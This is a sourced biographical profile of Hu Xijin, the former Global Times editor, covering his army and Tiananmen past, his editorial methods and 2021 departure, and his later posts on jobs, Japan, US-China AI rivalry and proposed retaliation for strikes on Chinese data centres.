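# Hu Xijin: Global Times editor and nationalist commentator

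## Who is Hu Xijin, and how did he become a party journalist?

Hu Xijin (born 1960) is a Chinese journalist and political commentator who edited the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid, from 2005 to 2021. Foreign reporters quote him because he speaks more bluntly than Chinese officials, often in English, and because many reporters suspect he knows what those officials think. Hu gave CNN a different reason in 2019, saying that he and his staff "reflect true sentiments of Chinese society" (quoted in Disis and Gan, *Top editor at nationalist Chinese state tabloid retires*). In December 2021, two days before Hu announced his retirement, the writer Han Zhang called him "China's most famous propagandist" in a Guardian profile, which Goldkorn (2021) recommended in *Editor’s note for Tuesday, December 14, 2021*.

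People in China and abroad still search Hu's posts for political meaning. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”* attributes this to the Global Times' special position in China's propaganda system.

### The party and its two newspapers

The People's Daily is the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, the few hundred senior officials who form the party's top body between congresses. The committee controls the paper directly (Bodeen, 2009). The People's Daily owns and publishes the Global Times. It started the tabloid as a weekly in 1993, according to Quartz's *Inside the Global Times, China’s hawkish, belligerent state tabloid*, and added an English edition in 2009. The tabloid's staff work inside the People's Daily compound in Beijing.

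The party owns the Global Times indirectly, and people disagree about how much that distance matters. Hu thinks it matters a lot. In a 2016 Quartz interview, *Global Times editor Hu Xijin on US-China relations, press freedom in China*, he rejected the label "party media" for his paper and called it "market-driven media", meaning a party-owned paper funded by sales and advertising instead of state money. He also said in the interview that the party had appointed him, that his tone was in line with the party's and that he would never turn against it.

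David Bandurski, who directs the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, told CNN that the Global Times is a spin-off and "not that central", and that institutional rank matters in China. Former employees told The China Project for *Hu Xijin, China’s greatest internet troll* (2020) that Hu thinks of the People's Daily as the party's dutiful first wife and of his own paper as the second wife, who complains out loud.

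### Nanjing and the army

Hu entered this system through the military. In 1978, aged 18, he enrolled at a college in Nanjing where the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, trained military diplomats. The China Project describes drills at five in the morning and officers who told the cadets they now belonged to the revolution. He finished the course in 1982 and joined the party in 1986. In 2011 he said this training had left him feeling obliged to "journalistically defend the nation".

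The available profiles give almost no detail about what Hu did in the army after 1982. Quartz's profile of the Global Times calls him a "former army officer" but gives no rank, unit or dates. Huanqiu's *《环球时报》总编辑胡锡进* (2015), a short official biography on the Global Times's Chinese website, begins with his master's degree in 1989 and does not mention the army. The China Project's profile goes straight from the cadets' drills to his first foreign posting.

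In the spring of 1989, Hu was still in the army while finishing a master's degree in Russian literature at Beijing Foreign Studies University, a civilian institution. He told Quartz that he was then "a student, as well as a military man". He wore plain clothes on campus but remained under strict military rules. He joined the People's Daily before the end of the year and most likely left the army in 1989 to take the job, though nothing in his official biography confirms or contradicts this.

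When Quartz asked Hu how he knew what party officials were thinking, he answered that he was a party member, had worked for the army, and had many friends in the foreign ministry and "the security department" with whom he often met and talked. He could well have such friends, since he trained among future military diplomats and spent about eleven years in uniform. But without knowing what his job in the army was, outsiders can't judge how senior these friends were or how much they told him.

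### Tiananmen Square

In the spring of 1989, students filled Tiananmen Square in central Beijing and called for democracy. On the night of June 3, the army moved in to clear them out and killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Hu says he was among the protesters every day until shortly before the end. "I was very radical," he told Quartz. He and others in the square listened to Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, and he told CNN that it was "immensely encouraging" to hear American leaders support them. According to The China Project, he told the New York Times that he had hoped China could become a democracy like the United States.

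He was also careful, because a soldier at a demonstration ran a greater risk than an ordinary student. He told Quartz that the army would have caught him if it had discovered he was there. He stayed out of the hunger strike, left before the troops arrived, and believes that nobody filmed him. When the interviewer suggested that he could not otherwise have graduated and gone to work for the People's Daily, he said he did not want to discuss the details.

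All of this comes from Hu, so AFP's *Firebrand Chinese state newspaper editor retires* (2021) calls him a "self-described" former protester. There is some reason to believe that he took part. The protests are still a political taboo in China, so the editor of a party-owned paper had little to gain at home by inventing a part in them. He also told broadly the same story to Quartz in 2016 and to CNN in 2019.

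But the story has also been useful to him. He told CNN about the Voice of America broadcasts to argue that Washington was inciting the 2019 Hong Kong protests in the same way, which turns his own enthusiasm at 29 into evidence of foreign meddling. His presence in the square is quite believable, but he is the only source for how committed he was and why he left when he did.

The People's Daily, the party's own newspaper, hired him into its international department that same year, within months of the crackdown. If Hu is right that the army never found out he had protested, the paper probably didn't know either and saw him as a soldier who spoke good Russian.

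### The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia

Hu told Quartz that he went to the Soviet Union shortly after the crackdown and that the country broke up during that period. As a student of Russian, he had thought of it as a kind of paradise. He found it poorer than China and, by his account, on the edge of starvation. Huanqiu lists no Soviet posting, so this may have been an assignment or a long visit while he worked for the international department in Beijing.

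His time in Yugoslavia is better documented. According to his official biography, he was the People's Daily's correspondent there from 1993 to 1996, made reporting trips into Bosnia during the war, and wrote a book of field notes from the front. The China Project dates the start of his three years as a war correspondent in Bosnia to 1990, but the fighting there began in 1992. Photographs Hu gave to Quartz fit the official dates. Two from 1994 show him with French peacekeepers in Sarajevo and interviewing Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander whom a UN tribunal charged with genocide.

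Hu says the collapses of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia changed his politics. He describes the students of 1989, himself included, as idealists who believed that political freedom would make China something like America. In his account, the Soviet Union then fell into poverty and Yugoslavia into war as their communist governments lost control, while China kept its ruling party and developed. He concludes that a country in transition has to keep the process under control, and that in China only the party can do so. "Once unrest breaks out," he told a state outlet in 2016, individuals can no longer control it.

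He thinks China is especially vulnerable because it is moving from a planned economy to a market one, and from a traditional society to a modern one, in the age of the internet, when a local blunder can become a national scandal within hours. Western countries, he told Quartz, went through their transitions before the internet existed. He added that critics blame every Chinese failure on the political system, which he says does not happen to the United States or India. For these reasons, he worries that China might "lose control all of a sudden". He also said that his own home and money are in China and that he would have nowhere to escape to.

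This leaves room for some kinds of reform. In the same interview, Hu said he wanted the government to tolerate more criticism, and he described the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, as a temporary measure that a stronger China could do without. He expects press freedom to arrive by trial and error, with the authorities opening up a little and then tightening again. But he rules out a national vote, saying that one person, one vote is "definitely not okay in China" because American-style elections would immediately bring unrest.

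The argument rests on two disasters, which are too few to establish a rule. Poland and Czechoslovakia also gave up communist rule in 1989 and neither went to war, and Czechoslovakia split peacefully in 1993. It is also not obvious that Yugoslavia fell apart because its communists were too weak. Nationalist politicians, several of them former communists, did much of the damage, and a reporter could as easily have returned from Sarajevo warning against nationalism.

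It is also unclear when Hu reached these conclusions. The surviving accounts in English date mostly from 2011 onwards, some fifteen years or more after he left the Balkans, and the people quoted in key passages are hard to trace. One is a veteran American journalist in Yugoslavia who, Hu says, told him that the Communist Party held China together and that nobody should ever weaken its leadership. Hu would not name the man or his employer.

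Another is an adviser to Ukraine's president, who told him that a government in transition should "never lose control of the reforms". This neatly sums up Hu's creed, but by his own account he heard it in about 2013 or 2014, after at least eight years running the Global Times. The part of the argument about China's success can only have come to him gradually, because most of the growth he points to came after 1993.

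His account of the conversion may still be true, since many Chinese people of his generation were frightened by the Soviet collapse. But The China Project warns that most of what outsiders know about Hu comes from interviews with foreign media, nearly all in his office, and that these give him a chance to shape the story. His book on Bosnia would be better evidence of what he thought at the time.

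### Deputy editor, 1996 to 2005

After returning from Yugoslavia, Hu became deputy editor of the Global Times, a post he held from 1996 to 2005, according to Huanqiu. Quartz's profile also dates the promotion to 1996 but places it after "nearly two decades" at the parent paper. That can't be right, because he had started there only seven years earlier, in 1989. The writer may have been thinking of the sixteen years between his hiring and his appointment as editor in 2005.

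The paper changed a lot while he was deputy. It had begun with tidbits about political celebrities, and Quartz reports that it became popular only once it started appealing to national pride. The turning point came in May 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The US government called the bombing an accident, and the Chinese public was furious. The Global Times reported from the scene and published a special edition that led with an ambassador's account of how he survived. The edition sold 780,000 copies, almost double the usual figure. In 2001, after the paper covered the September 11 attacks, its daily circulation reached two million.

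Hu had reported from Yugoslavia until three years before the bombing, so he knew the country. Quartz does not say what he did for the special edition, and his official biography mentions only that he won a national award that year as an outstanding young worker in foreign affairs.

He went back to war reporting in 2003, travelling to the Gulf to cover the American invasion of Iraq. Another of his photographs shows him interviewing a US soldier on the Iraq-Kuwait border. Two years later he succeeded the founding editor, He Chongyuan, according to The China Story's *The Global Times (Huanqiu shibao 环球时报) in Retrospect*. The China Project considers him the obvious candidate by then because he spoke English and Russian and had reported from two wars.

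## How did he run the Global Times, and why did he leave?

Hu turned the Global Times from a weekly into a daily and ran it as a business. The Chinese edition relied on subscriptions, newsstand sales and advertising. Yao Li, the managing editor, told The Economist (*Trial-balloonist or troll?*, 2018) that three and a half of every ten yuan the tabloid made went to its owner, the People's Daily.

Hu called the Global Times "market-driven media" in a 2016 interview with Quartz, but that described the Chinese edition at most. *Battling for influence*, Hornby's Financial Times profile from the same year, reported that the state directly subsidised the English edition. Hu had expected that edition to lose 20 million yuan in its first year, 2009, and told Hornby he "couldn't carry losses like that". In 2019 the foreign ministry also gave the Global Times a three-year contract to monitor social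 media abroad.

By 2016 the Global Times often failed to sell any full-page advertisements. Its website made a profit of 8 million yuan in 2015, after at least five years of losses.

| Year | Chinese edition | English edition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2 million | not yet launched | Quartz, Hornby |
| 2016 | more than 1 million a day | about 100,000 | Quartz |
| 2018 | 1.5 million a day | 120,000 | The Economist |
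| 2019 | 2 million a day | no figure | The China Project |

These circulation figures are rough. Quartz describes the two million of 2001 as a daily figure, but Hornby says the paper was still a weekly then. If so, the paper sold more copies each week in 2016, at one million a day, than it did in 2001. Doubling print sales between 2016 and 2019 would be remarkable for any newspaper, and none of these publications cites an independent audit. Hu's own figures were also inconsistent. In 2016 he told Quartz that the Chinese website had 15 million visitors a day, but he told Hornby that 15 million was the total for print, website and social media together.

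### How the editorials were made

The paper was famous abroad for its commentary. Hu started writing brash editorials in 2009, according to The China Project, and stayed in charge of them until he left. Before each one, his staff collected opinions from experts and officials. Hu then dictated his view to an editor, sometimes from a plane or while driving, and the editor turned it into an article. Some ran under the byline Shan Renping.

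In July 2016, for example, Australia backed an international tribunal's ruling against China's claims in the South China Sea. A Global Times editorial called Australia a "paper cat" and warned that if it entered those waters it would be "an ideal target for China to warn and strike".

The Economist reported that military and government officials wrote some of the other hawkish commentaries under pseudonyms. Readers therefore could not tell whether a threat came from an official, Hu or a columnist.

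Hu's opinions also sometimes came before the reporting. According to The China Project, reporters were sent to find evidence for a view he already held and told to keep looking if they found the opposite. In 2011, one reporter struggled to find anyone angry about Prince William's wedding.

### Two bosses

The phrase "two bosses" came from Quartz's interviewer, who asked Hu whether the government or the market mattered more to him. Hu answered that the government mattered more on any given day, because "if it is against us, it will sanction us". He considered them equal in the long run, since officials would stop caring about a paper that had lost its readers. He told The Economist in 2018 that "the party and readers are both my gods". He added that the People's Daily or the party's Central Publicity Department, which supervises the media, could move him to another job with a single order.

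That last remark suggests that officials had more power over Hu than readers did, since they could remove him overnight and readers could only stop reading. Officials also influence what readers can buy. David Bandurski of the China Media Project told The China Project that controls on real journalism have skewed the market, making "cheap saber-rattling nationalism" a politically safe way to attract attention. On this view, Hu did respond to demand, but the party had already removed much of the competition.

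Hu described his ties to officials more carefully than his reputation suggests. He told Quartz that his paper probably printed what some officials were thinking. Because they had to make and carry out policy, he said, "they can't speak willfully, but I can". But he also said that such ideas might never become policy, that he would not dare claim to agree with officials every time, and that some of them disliked him.

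This makes his claim very hard to test. If Beijing later adopts a position from one of his editorials, Hu looks well informed, and if it doesn't, he can still say that officials privately agreed with him. Hu never said which officials he meant or whether they were likely to win the argument, which a foreign government reading the paper would need to know.

He also compared his paper's relations with the foreign and defence ministries to the New York Times's relations with the White House. The comparison fails because the White House can't appoint or reassign the New York Times's editor. Asked whether officials had ever ordered an editorial, Hu said it was rare but he couldn't say never, and refused to give examples. Chinese journalists told The China Project about phone calls in which propaganda officials reserved a topic for the Global Times.

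Fang Kecheng, a communications professor, puts more weight on the market. In the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Combative China Editor Whose Tweets Moved Markets Retires* (2021), he calls Hu "the symbolic figure of commercial nationalism in China", meaning patriotic content that pleases the party and sells. Fang notes that Hu was not a high-ranking official, despite speculation that he spoke for the authorities.

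Foreign diplomats wondered whether Hu was testing reactions to hardliners' ideas or simply trying to make money. When The Economist asked him, he suggested it was a bit of both. He said the paper tried to raise controversial topics in a way that might coincide with leaders' thinking, and that "the knack is knowing when would be a good time".

The column's best example is Xinjiang, a region in western China. Evidence was mounting that the authorities had sent hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, to re-education camps there. In August 2018, while Chinese spokesmen still denied that the camps existed, the English edition acknowledged "counter-terrorism education" in Xinjiang and defended it by pointing to its results. On September 13 an official from the State Council Information Office, the government's press office, defended "training centres" to reporters and criticized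 Europe for failing to stop extremism.

The sequence is consistent with a trial balloon. But the official could equally have borrowed a line he had seen Hu use successfully, in which case Hu could have had this influence without instructions. The Economist leaves both possibilities open.

### "Complex China"

Hu's 2013 book, *On the Complexity of China*, collects some of his editorials and explains the thinking behind them. He argues that China has achieved a great deal but has developed unevenly, and that journalists should judge it pragmatically, from neither the left nor the right. Quartz summarizes his theory as the idea that China is too big not to make some mistakes.

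Critics in China call this a lame excuse for official misconduct. In 2012, writing about the corruption case against the railway minister Liu Zhijun, Hu argued that no country can cure corruption and that the key is to keep it at a level the people can accept. Thousands of internet users responded, and many thought he was whitewashing corruption. Quartz's interviewer later asked whether the theory was just a way to ignore calls for reform, since every country is complex. Hu insisted that China is more complicated than others and repeated his argument that the country is in transition during the internet age.

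The critics have the better case. China's size may well explain why Beijing struggles to police a railway ministry, but it doesn't help anyone decide which failures to forgive. Hu's own standard, what the people can accept, only works if the people know how much corruption there is, and he was reluctant to tell them. He told The Economist that "micro-truth" was whether a particular incident happened, while "macro-truth" required the media to show the public that its interests and the party's were fundamentally the same. China is so vast, he said, that a paper reporting corruption every day would never reach the end of it.

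Chen Jibing, a senior Chinese journalist, accused the Global Times of selling "patriotic conspiracy theories" and said that Hu attacked critics' motives instead of debating the facts.

Peter Dahlin, a Swedish activist, trained Chinese rights lawyers until the authorities arrested and deported him. After the New York Times interviewed him, Hu mocked the Western media for admiring anyone who caused trouble in China. China blocks the New York Times, so many of Hu's readers knew the case only from state media, and one commented that Dahlin should have been shot.

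### 1989 and Ai Weiwei, in English

Hu had more freedom in the English-language edition. Western editors joined the new edition in 2009, hoping to take readers from China Daily, the older state paper in English, by covering stories it wouldn't dare publish. They described this aim to Index on Censorship, a free-expression group, which kept them anonymous in *Who is Hu Xijin* because the Global Times forbade its staff to talk to Western media.

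The edition was weeks old when it published a front-page story about the Tiananmen protests on their 20th anniversary, breaking the official silence. In 2011 it reported that the police had detained the artist Ai Weiwei, and got an exclusive interview with him after his release. It also covered the house arrest of the blind lawyer Chen Guangcheng.

One of the anonymous editors said the paper could run sensitive stories because it also ran editorials with the official line, "as if to cover their backs". It did so when it reported Ai's arrest. It also helped that the English edition reached only about a tenth as many people as the Chinese one. But The China Project found in 2020 that the 2009 articles about 1989 had disappeared from the website.

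Richard Burger, a former editor at the paper, alleged that after Ai's arrest the Chinese staff received orders to run an "astroturfing" campaign, a coordinated effort disguised as spontaneous public opinion, to support the government's attacks on Ai as a "maverick". Versions of the allegation differ on whether the party or Hu gave the order. It rests on Burger's word, but if he was right, the newsroom was reporting Ai's detention to foreigners while helping to discredit him at home.

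Staff at the paper also faced limits. According to an anonymous reporter, Hu assured his Chinese staff at a meeting that the paper would print anything without fear or favour. A journalist called Wen Tao tweeted from the meeting, and Hu had him fired.

### A diplomat and a regulator object, 2016

On March 30, 2016, Wu Jianmin, a former ambassador to France who advised the foreign ministry, criticised Hu in a speech to students in Beijing. He said the Global Times always published "very extreme and narrow-minded" articles and that Hu failed to understand the main trends in the world, according to China Digital Times' *Global Times Editor and Ex-Diplomat Square Off* (2016). Wu thought the main trend was peace and development. He said too many people still thought in terms of war and revolution and believed that if China couldn't defeat the United States, it should fight the Philippines, according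 to Zhou's *War of words erupts between Chinese ex-ambassador and editor of nationalist tabloid*.

Hu replied on Weibo, China's main microblogging site, that old-fashioned diplomats wanted journalists to repeat the foreign ministry's words like parrots. He called his paper's range of voices a "positive asset" for Chinese foreign policy. The next day the Global Times published a column in which Wu urged calm over the South China Sea and ruled out a war there between China and the United States.

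Li (2016), in *A welcome and useful debate on diplomacy*, approved of the quarrel in China Daily, another state paper, saying that the two men stood for different camps and that policymakers could learn from both. If Hu had simply been printing the foreign ministry's views, he could hardly have argued like this with one of its advisers.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, was less tolerant. In April 2016 the Global Times website had polled readers on whether China should take Taiwan by force. About 85 per cent said yes, and 58 per cent of those thought the best time was within five years. The result embarrassed Beijing just before the May 20 inauguration of Taiwan's new president, Tsai Ing-wen, whose party favours independence.

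The regulator summoned the paper's managers on May 9 and circulated a written criticism to other news sites. According to China Digital Times's translation in *Global Times Criticized for Taiwan, Trump Reporting* (2016), the regulator accused the paper's website of repeatedly hyping sensitive events and told all news sites to stop running opinion polls.

The notice also singled out two articles. One was an editorial about Donald Trump that included a phrase Chinese internet users use to mock their own government, as the South China Morning Post explained in *Chinese newspaper Global Times blasted over editorial on Donald Trump*. The other was a commentary on the coming release of the last person still in prison over the 1989 protests. The regulator gave the paper a month to correct itself and teach all its editorial staff to keep in line with the party.

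Hu confirmed the warning to Quartz a few months later. He said such things happened quite often and added, "I'm still sitting here, right?" In 2011 he had said he often had to write apologies to displeased officials.

The regulator had just reprimanded the Global Times for its article about the prisoner. Quartz therefore overstated the paper's freedom when it cited that article and concluded that the 1989 protests were "no longer a sensitive topic" there. The reprimand also makes it unlikely that the leadership had approved the Taiwan poll to test public reaction. More likely, Hu misjudged what he could get away with and kept his job because officials still found him useful.

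### The departure of December 2021

Rumours that Hu was about to be replaced began months before he left. In June 2021 the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported that Wu Qimin, a deputy head of the People's Daily's international desk, was being prepared for his job. On December 15 Sing Tao, a pro-Beijing newspaper in Hong Kong, reported that Hu would soon retire and that the central leadership wanted to strengthen the Global Times's "political guidance".

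Hu confirmed his departure on Weibo just after noon the next day. He wrote that it was time to retire, that he had submitted the paperwork, and that he would keep writing for the paper as a "special commentator".

Hu had been both editor-in-chief and secretary of the paper's party committee. Wu Qimin, who had spent three decades on international news and written a book about high-level diplomacy, took over as editor. Fan Zhengwei, then 41 and a deputy head of the People's Daily's commentary department, became party secretary and president, a new post above Wu's. According to the China Media Project, Fan had written 119 commentaries for the People's Daily under his own name and was one of the few staff members who met Xi Jinping, China's leader, when Xi visited the paper in 2016 and called on the media to serve the party.

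Age is the simplest explanation for the change. Sing Tao put the official retirement age at 60, and Hu was 61. Radio Free Asia's *Retiring China Global Times chief Hu Xijin is a tough-talking act* reported that the media commentator Andy Mok saw no other reason for it. This fits the June rumour, since a paper normally looks for a successor once its editor is past retirement age. But age doesn't explain why the party created a new post and gave it to one of its own commentary writers.

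Tighter political control explains that better. Sing Tao reported, without naming a source, that the leadership wanted it, but the new structure is itself evidence. The journalist Chang Ping also saw significance in two people replacing one, and suggested that propaganda officials wanted to rein in the paper's nationalism. Goldkorn (2021), in *Editor's note for Thursday, December 16, 2021*, went further and argued that Xi would no longer let anyone else speak for China. Both men spoke on the record, but they were offering interpretations and did not claim inside information.

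A third theory concerns the tennis player Peng Shuai, who in November 2021 accused a retired senior party official of sexual assault. As alarm about her grew abroad, Hu wrote on Twitter that she was safe and well and posted videos of her in a Beijing restaurant, Stanway reported for Reuters. The government had said almost nothing about her, so his posts strengthened the impression that he was speaking for it.

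The China Media Project found these posts clumsy and wondered whether they had angered someone powerful. It also reported, citing unnamed sources, that the party had removed Hu for reasons that were not yet clear, so even those sources did not say that Peng was the cause. The posts may have affected the timing, but Zaobao had named his successor five months before Peng made her accusation.

The Diplomat's *Is China Putting Wolf Warriors on a Leash* (2022) links his departure to a softer foreign message, after Xi called in May 2021 for a more lovable image of China abroad. It treats Hu as perhaps the most prominent "wolf warrior", a term for China's combative diplomats and commentators, to be reined in. The article attributes the claim that Beijing directed his exit to "some sources" and quotes the same phrase about political guidance that Sing Tao used, so it is probably repeating Sing Tao's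 anonymous claim rather than independently confirming it.

Hu was also an odd target for a campaign against harshness that year. In May he criticised an official account for mocking India's Covid cremations, and other nationalists attacked him for being soft. They attacked him again when he defended the computer company Lenovo against claims that it had sold state-owned assets too cheaply. Global Voices reports that these disputes led some people to believe he had been forced out for lacking party spirit. *Chinese Newspaper Removes Editorial Calling for More Media Freedom* (Gallo, 2021) reports that in November the Global Times published, and then apparently removed, a column by Hu complaining that journalism was becoming "more and more difficult".

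Most likely, Hu left when he did because of his age, and the party used his departure to bring the paper under closer control. If the leadership had wanted to punish him, it could also have taken away his social media accounts. Liu Jiming, a popular nationalist writer, urged the propaganda authorities to do so, but they let Hu keep them.

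## How does he use Weibo, X and video, and what does he say there about AI?

Hu left the Global Times in December 2021 but has kept posting on his social media accounts. He posts in Chinese for readers at home and in English for foreigners. The two audiences barely overlap, because China blocks X (called Twitter until 2023) and few foreigners read Weibo.

### Weibo and the Chinese platforms

Hu had 24.82 million followers on Weibo in 2024, about twelve times the highest reported daily sales of the Global Times. The comparison slightly overstates his popularity, because following him is free, and some followers may have stopped using Weibo years ago or may follow him to laugh at him. Many people do mock him, and his Chinese nickname is "Frisbee Hu", after a joke that he fetches whatever the government throws.

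His Chinese posts are often short essays. He calls himself "Lao Hu" (Old Hu), numbers his arguments and likes to grant the other side a point before disagreeing. He also publishes on WeChat, China's main messaging app. His essays appear under his name on the news portal Ifeng, through a service that lets users upload articles. Ifeng attaches a notice that it only stores them.

Other Chinese news sites then report the posts as news. To a foreign reader, a headline about a proposal from Hu Xijin can look like a signal from the state media, although it began as a post he wrote in retirement.

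### Video

Hu moved into video while still editor. In September 2015 he appeared in a short clip defending communism against Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised a Communist Youth League slogan. He then launched an online talk show called *Hu Kan*, which Global Voices' *Top Editor of Chinese Tabloid Global Times Defends Patriotism* translates as "Hu's Talking". The name is a pun, since *hu kan* also means to ramble.

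The show opened with a cartoon of Hu. In the first episode, Hu reminisced about starting college after the Cultural Revolution and about reporting from Bosnia. He then attacked the phrase "patriotic thief", internet slang for people whose love of country is overzealous or self-serving. In Chinese it differs by one syllable from the usual word for a traitor. Hu said he knew English, Russian and Serbian, and that the two words could not be combined in any of them. Guan Xin, a freelance translator, replied on Weibo that English has the word "patrioteer", for someone who profits from patriotism.

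The episode had more than 200,000 plays in two days and drew many hostile comments. Global Voices reported that a photograph of an official document was circulating online. According to the document, the People's Daily had given Hu a disciplinary warning, and he had used the budget for a media forum in 2013 to take his guests on a three-day tour of Poland. One Weibo user called him "a typical patriotic thief".

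Hu later made a series of video commentaries called "Hu Says". He has also posted videos on YouTube, which China blocks, so those are mainly for viewers abroad.

### X and the trade war

In 2019, while the United States and China were raising tariffs on each other, financial traders watched Hu's Twitter account for hints of Beijing's next move. The profile in which Fang Kecheng discussed Hu's commercial nationalism was published when Hu retired, and its headline described him as an editor "whose tweets moved markets".

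Traders who expected Hu's posts to move prices had reason to read them first, even if he was guessing. Their attention is therefore evidence that people believed he had good sources, but much weaker evidence that he did.

Much of his trade-war writing was also plain advocacy. In August 2019 President Trump said he had "ordered" American companies to look for alternatives to China. A few days later the American retailer Costco opened a store in Shanghai and had to close it early because of the crowds. Hu wrote that American companies had "voted with their feet and proved decoupling is a delusion" (decoupling means separating the two economies).

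The store and the crowds were real. But Costco must have planned the opening long before Trump gave his order, so the opening couldn't show how companies were responding to the order. The post also contained nothing about what Beijing would do next.

Hu also helped shape how people in China saw the dispute. When China's chief negotiator, Liu He, travelled to Washington for talks, Hu compared the trip to the Hongmen Banquet, a feast in 206 BC at which the host's adviser plotted to have the guest killed. Chinese readers would recognise the allusion, and it prepared them for the talks to fail because of American bad faith.

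Hu made his most notorious threat in English in July 2022, after he retired. Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, was about to visit Taiwan. Hu wrote that if American fighter jets escorted her, Chinese jets should obstruct them, and that if this failed it would be acceptable to shoot down her plane. Pelosi landed in Taipei on August 2 without being fired on, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. Anyone who had read Hu's post as a warning from Beijing would have badly misjudged China's response.

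### A retired commentator's subjects

When Hu left the Global Times, he said he would keep writing for it as a "special commentator". In a post on September 4, 2026, he instead called himself a retired media worker and a "KOL" (key opinion leader, the Chinese business term for an influencer), and said he was offering his views as a private citizen. Chinese news sites that year called him a veteran journalist or the paper's former editor. He may still hold the special commentator title, but he doesn't seem to rely on it.

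He now writes about much more than foreign policy, and often about employment. In September 2026 he commented on Xingyu, a listed company that makes car lamps. It had hired 440 new graduates and pushed out 107 of them within a month of their start, as the technology site Kuai Keji reported.

Xingyu apologised and paid compensation. Hu argued that the money didn't cover the loss, because many of the graduates had turned down other offers. They had also lost their official status as fresh graduates, which gives access to government jobs closed to others. He wanted regulators to investigate fully and Xingyu to promise the 107 graduates priority when it next hired engineers. He pointed out that the local labour authorities had looked into the case without explaining why the company had done it.

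He is gentler about the stock market, where he trades with his own money and posts about the results. On November 25, 2026, after a bad day, he wrote that "we all lost money today" and that it hurt. He added that small investors who hadn't sold were among the people most optimistic about the future, and that their speculation was the most decent kind in the world. TMTPost, a business news site, quoted him calling them the Chinese economy's true "positive energy", a phrase the party uses for uplifting attitudes. He presented the losses as a form of patriotism and blamed nobody for them, although he had named a culprit and demanded a remedy in the Xingyu case.

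Hu also quarrels with other nationalists, such as Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications commentator who claimed that foreign influence had riddled China's legal profession "like a sieve". Xiang wanted to bar people who had studied abroad from teaching law in all but a handful of universities.

In a long reply on September 27, 2026, Hu called this inflammatory and absurd. He argued that modern Chinese civil law had borrowed concepts such as property rights and contract from Germany and France, and that China needs lawyers who understand foreign systems because it faces more and more trade disputes. He accused Xiang of caring only about applause and traffic. He also invited readers to show Xiang's post to any Chinese AI model, betting that none would find it constructive.

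Hu defended the lawyers in a liberal tone but stayed well inside official policy. He stressed that the party leads the whole lawmaking process, and he quoted a 2023 directive from the party and government that called for more experts in foreign law. It was Xiang who had strayed from Beijing's position. The quarrel is therefore poor evidence about Hu's independence, but it does show that he will use party documents against people who consider themselves more patriotic than he is.

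### Attack and moderation over Japan

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could create a situation in which Japan's forces might act. Beijing reacted furiously. In a November 12 post on X, Hu called Takaichi an evil witch and said she had set off a new round of hatred between the Chinese and Japanese peoples.

Five days later he discussed the Ryukyu Islands, which include Okinawa and which Japan annexed in the nineteenth century. He said an independent Ryukyu state could return if China helped the islanders win self-determination, and he warned Japan not to obstruct China's "sacred right and goal of national reunification".

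On November 25 he changed his tone. He complained that state media were using "harsh language that does not reflect the actual situation" about Takaichi and Japan, and warned against "exaggerated" and "superficial" information.

It is hard to see how calling a prime minister a witch meets the standard Hu set for state media thirteen days later. He could say that one can despise a foreign leader and still want one's own newspapers to describe her country accurately.

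He may have decided that the anger had gone far enough, or sensed that officials thought so. His quarrels in 2021, when other nationalists called him soft on India, suggest that he habitually helps stir up arguments and then objects when others take them further than he likes. He can then point to something he said whatever the outcome, much as he could with his vague claims about friendly officials when he was an editor.

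### AI as a contest with America

On July 23, 2026, Hu advised two of China's best-known AI executives, Moonshot AI founder Yang Zhilin and DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng, to stay away from the United States. He gave their core colleagues the same advice, and said they should all also avoid Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

He feared that Washington would detain them on trumped-up charges of stealing intellectual property or threatening national security. According to the technology outlet Bianews, he thought such arrests would hurt the two companies and frighten other leading AI scientists in China. He conceded that it might never happen. But China.com, which quoted him more fully, reported that he called the United States a "political rogue state" that was always tempted to frame its rivals when it struggled to compete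 with them.

The post followed several days of American accusations about Moonshot's model Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had stolen from American models on a large scale through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. He also said the company had probably gained access to restricted Nvidia servers by deception. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, made similar charges and said sanctions were on the agenda.

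OpenAI and Anthropic joined in, and Hu attributed this to hysteria over how fast Chinese models were catching up. In his view, the American companies had wanted an AI monopoly, and Kimi K3 had now shattered that hope, as DeepSeek had before.

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers also doubted the accusations, pointing to a lack of evidence for distillation. Some credited the model's technical innovations. This supports Hu's complaint about the charges, but it doesn't show that Washington planned to arrest anyone.

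Hu cited the precedent of Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, whom Canada detained in December 2018 at the request of the United States. He told America at the time that if it could not beat Huawei in the market, it should "not use despicable means and play dirty". In 2026 he applied the same theory to AI laboratories, and said that Meng's eventual return to China had also taught the Five Eyes countries a lesson.

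The precedent is enough to support travel advice, since it shows that an American ally will detain a Chinese executive. It is weaker evidence that the charges are always invented. American prosecutors accused Meng of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran, and she acknowledged doing so in the 2021 agreement that let her go home.

On September 4, Hu posted about a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that discussed military strikes on Chinese data centres as a way to stop China from being first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work). He said the study openly promoted such strikes, but acknowledged that its lead author, Jacob Stokes, had warned they could lead to full-scale war.

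Hu proposed that China treat any such attack as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and, at the same time, targets in the United States. For the American mainland he suggested intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads, which he thought affordable at a few hundred million yuan each. He also repeated his demand for more nuclear weapons. In May 2020 he had asked for 100 more DF-41 intercontinental missiles, and he now wanted China to pass 1,000 usable warheads as soon as possible.

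He said that he was not hoping for war and that a firm stance would make one less likely. But the plan is dangerous because Americans watching a long-range missile approach could not tell whether its warhead was conventional, and might respond as if it were nuclear.

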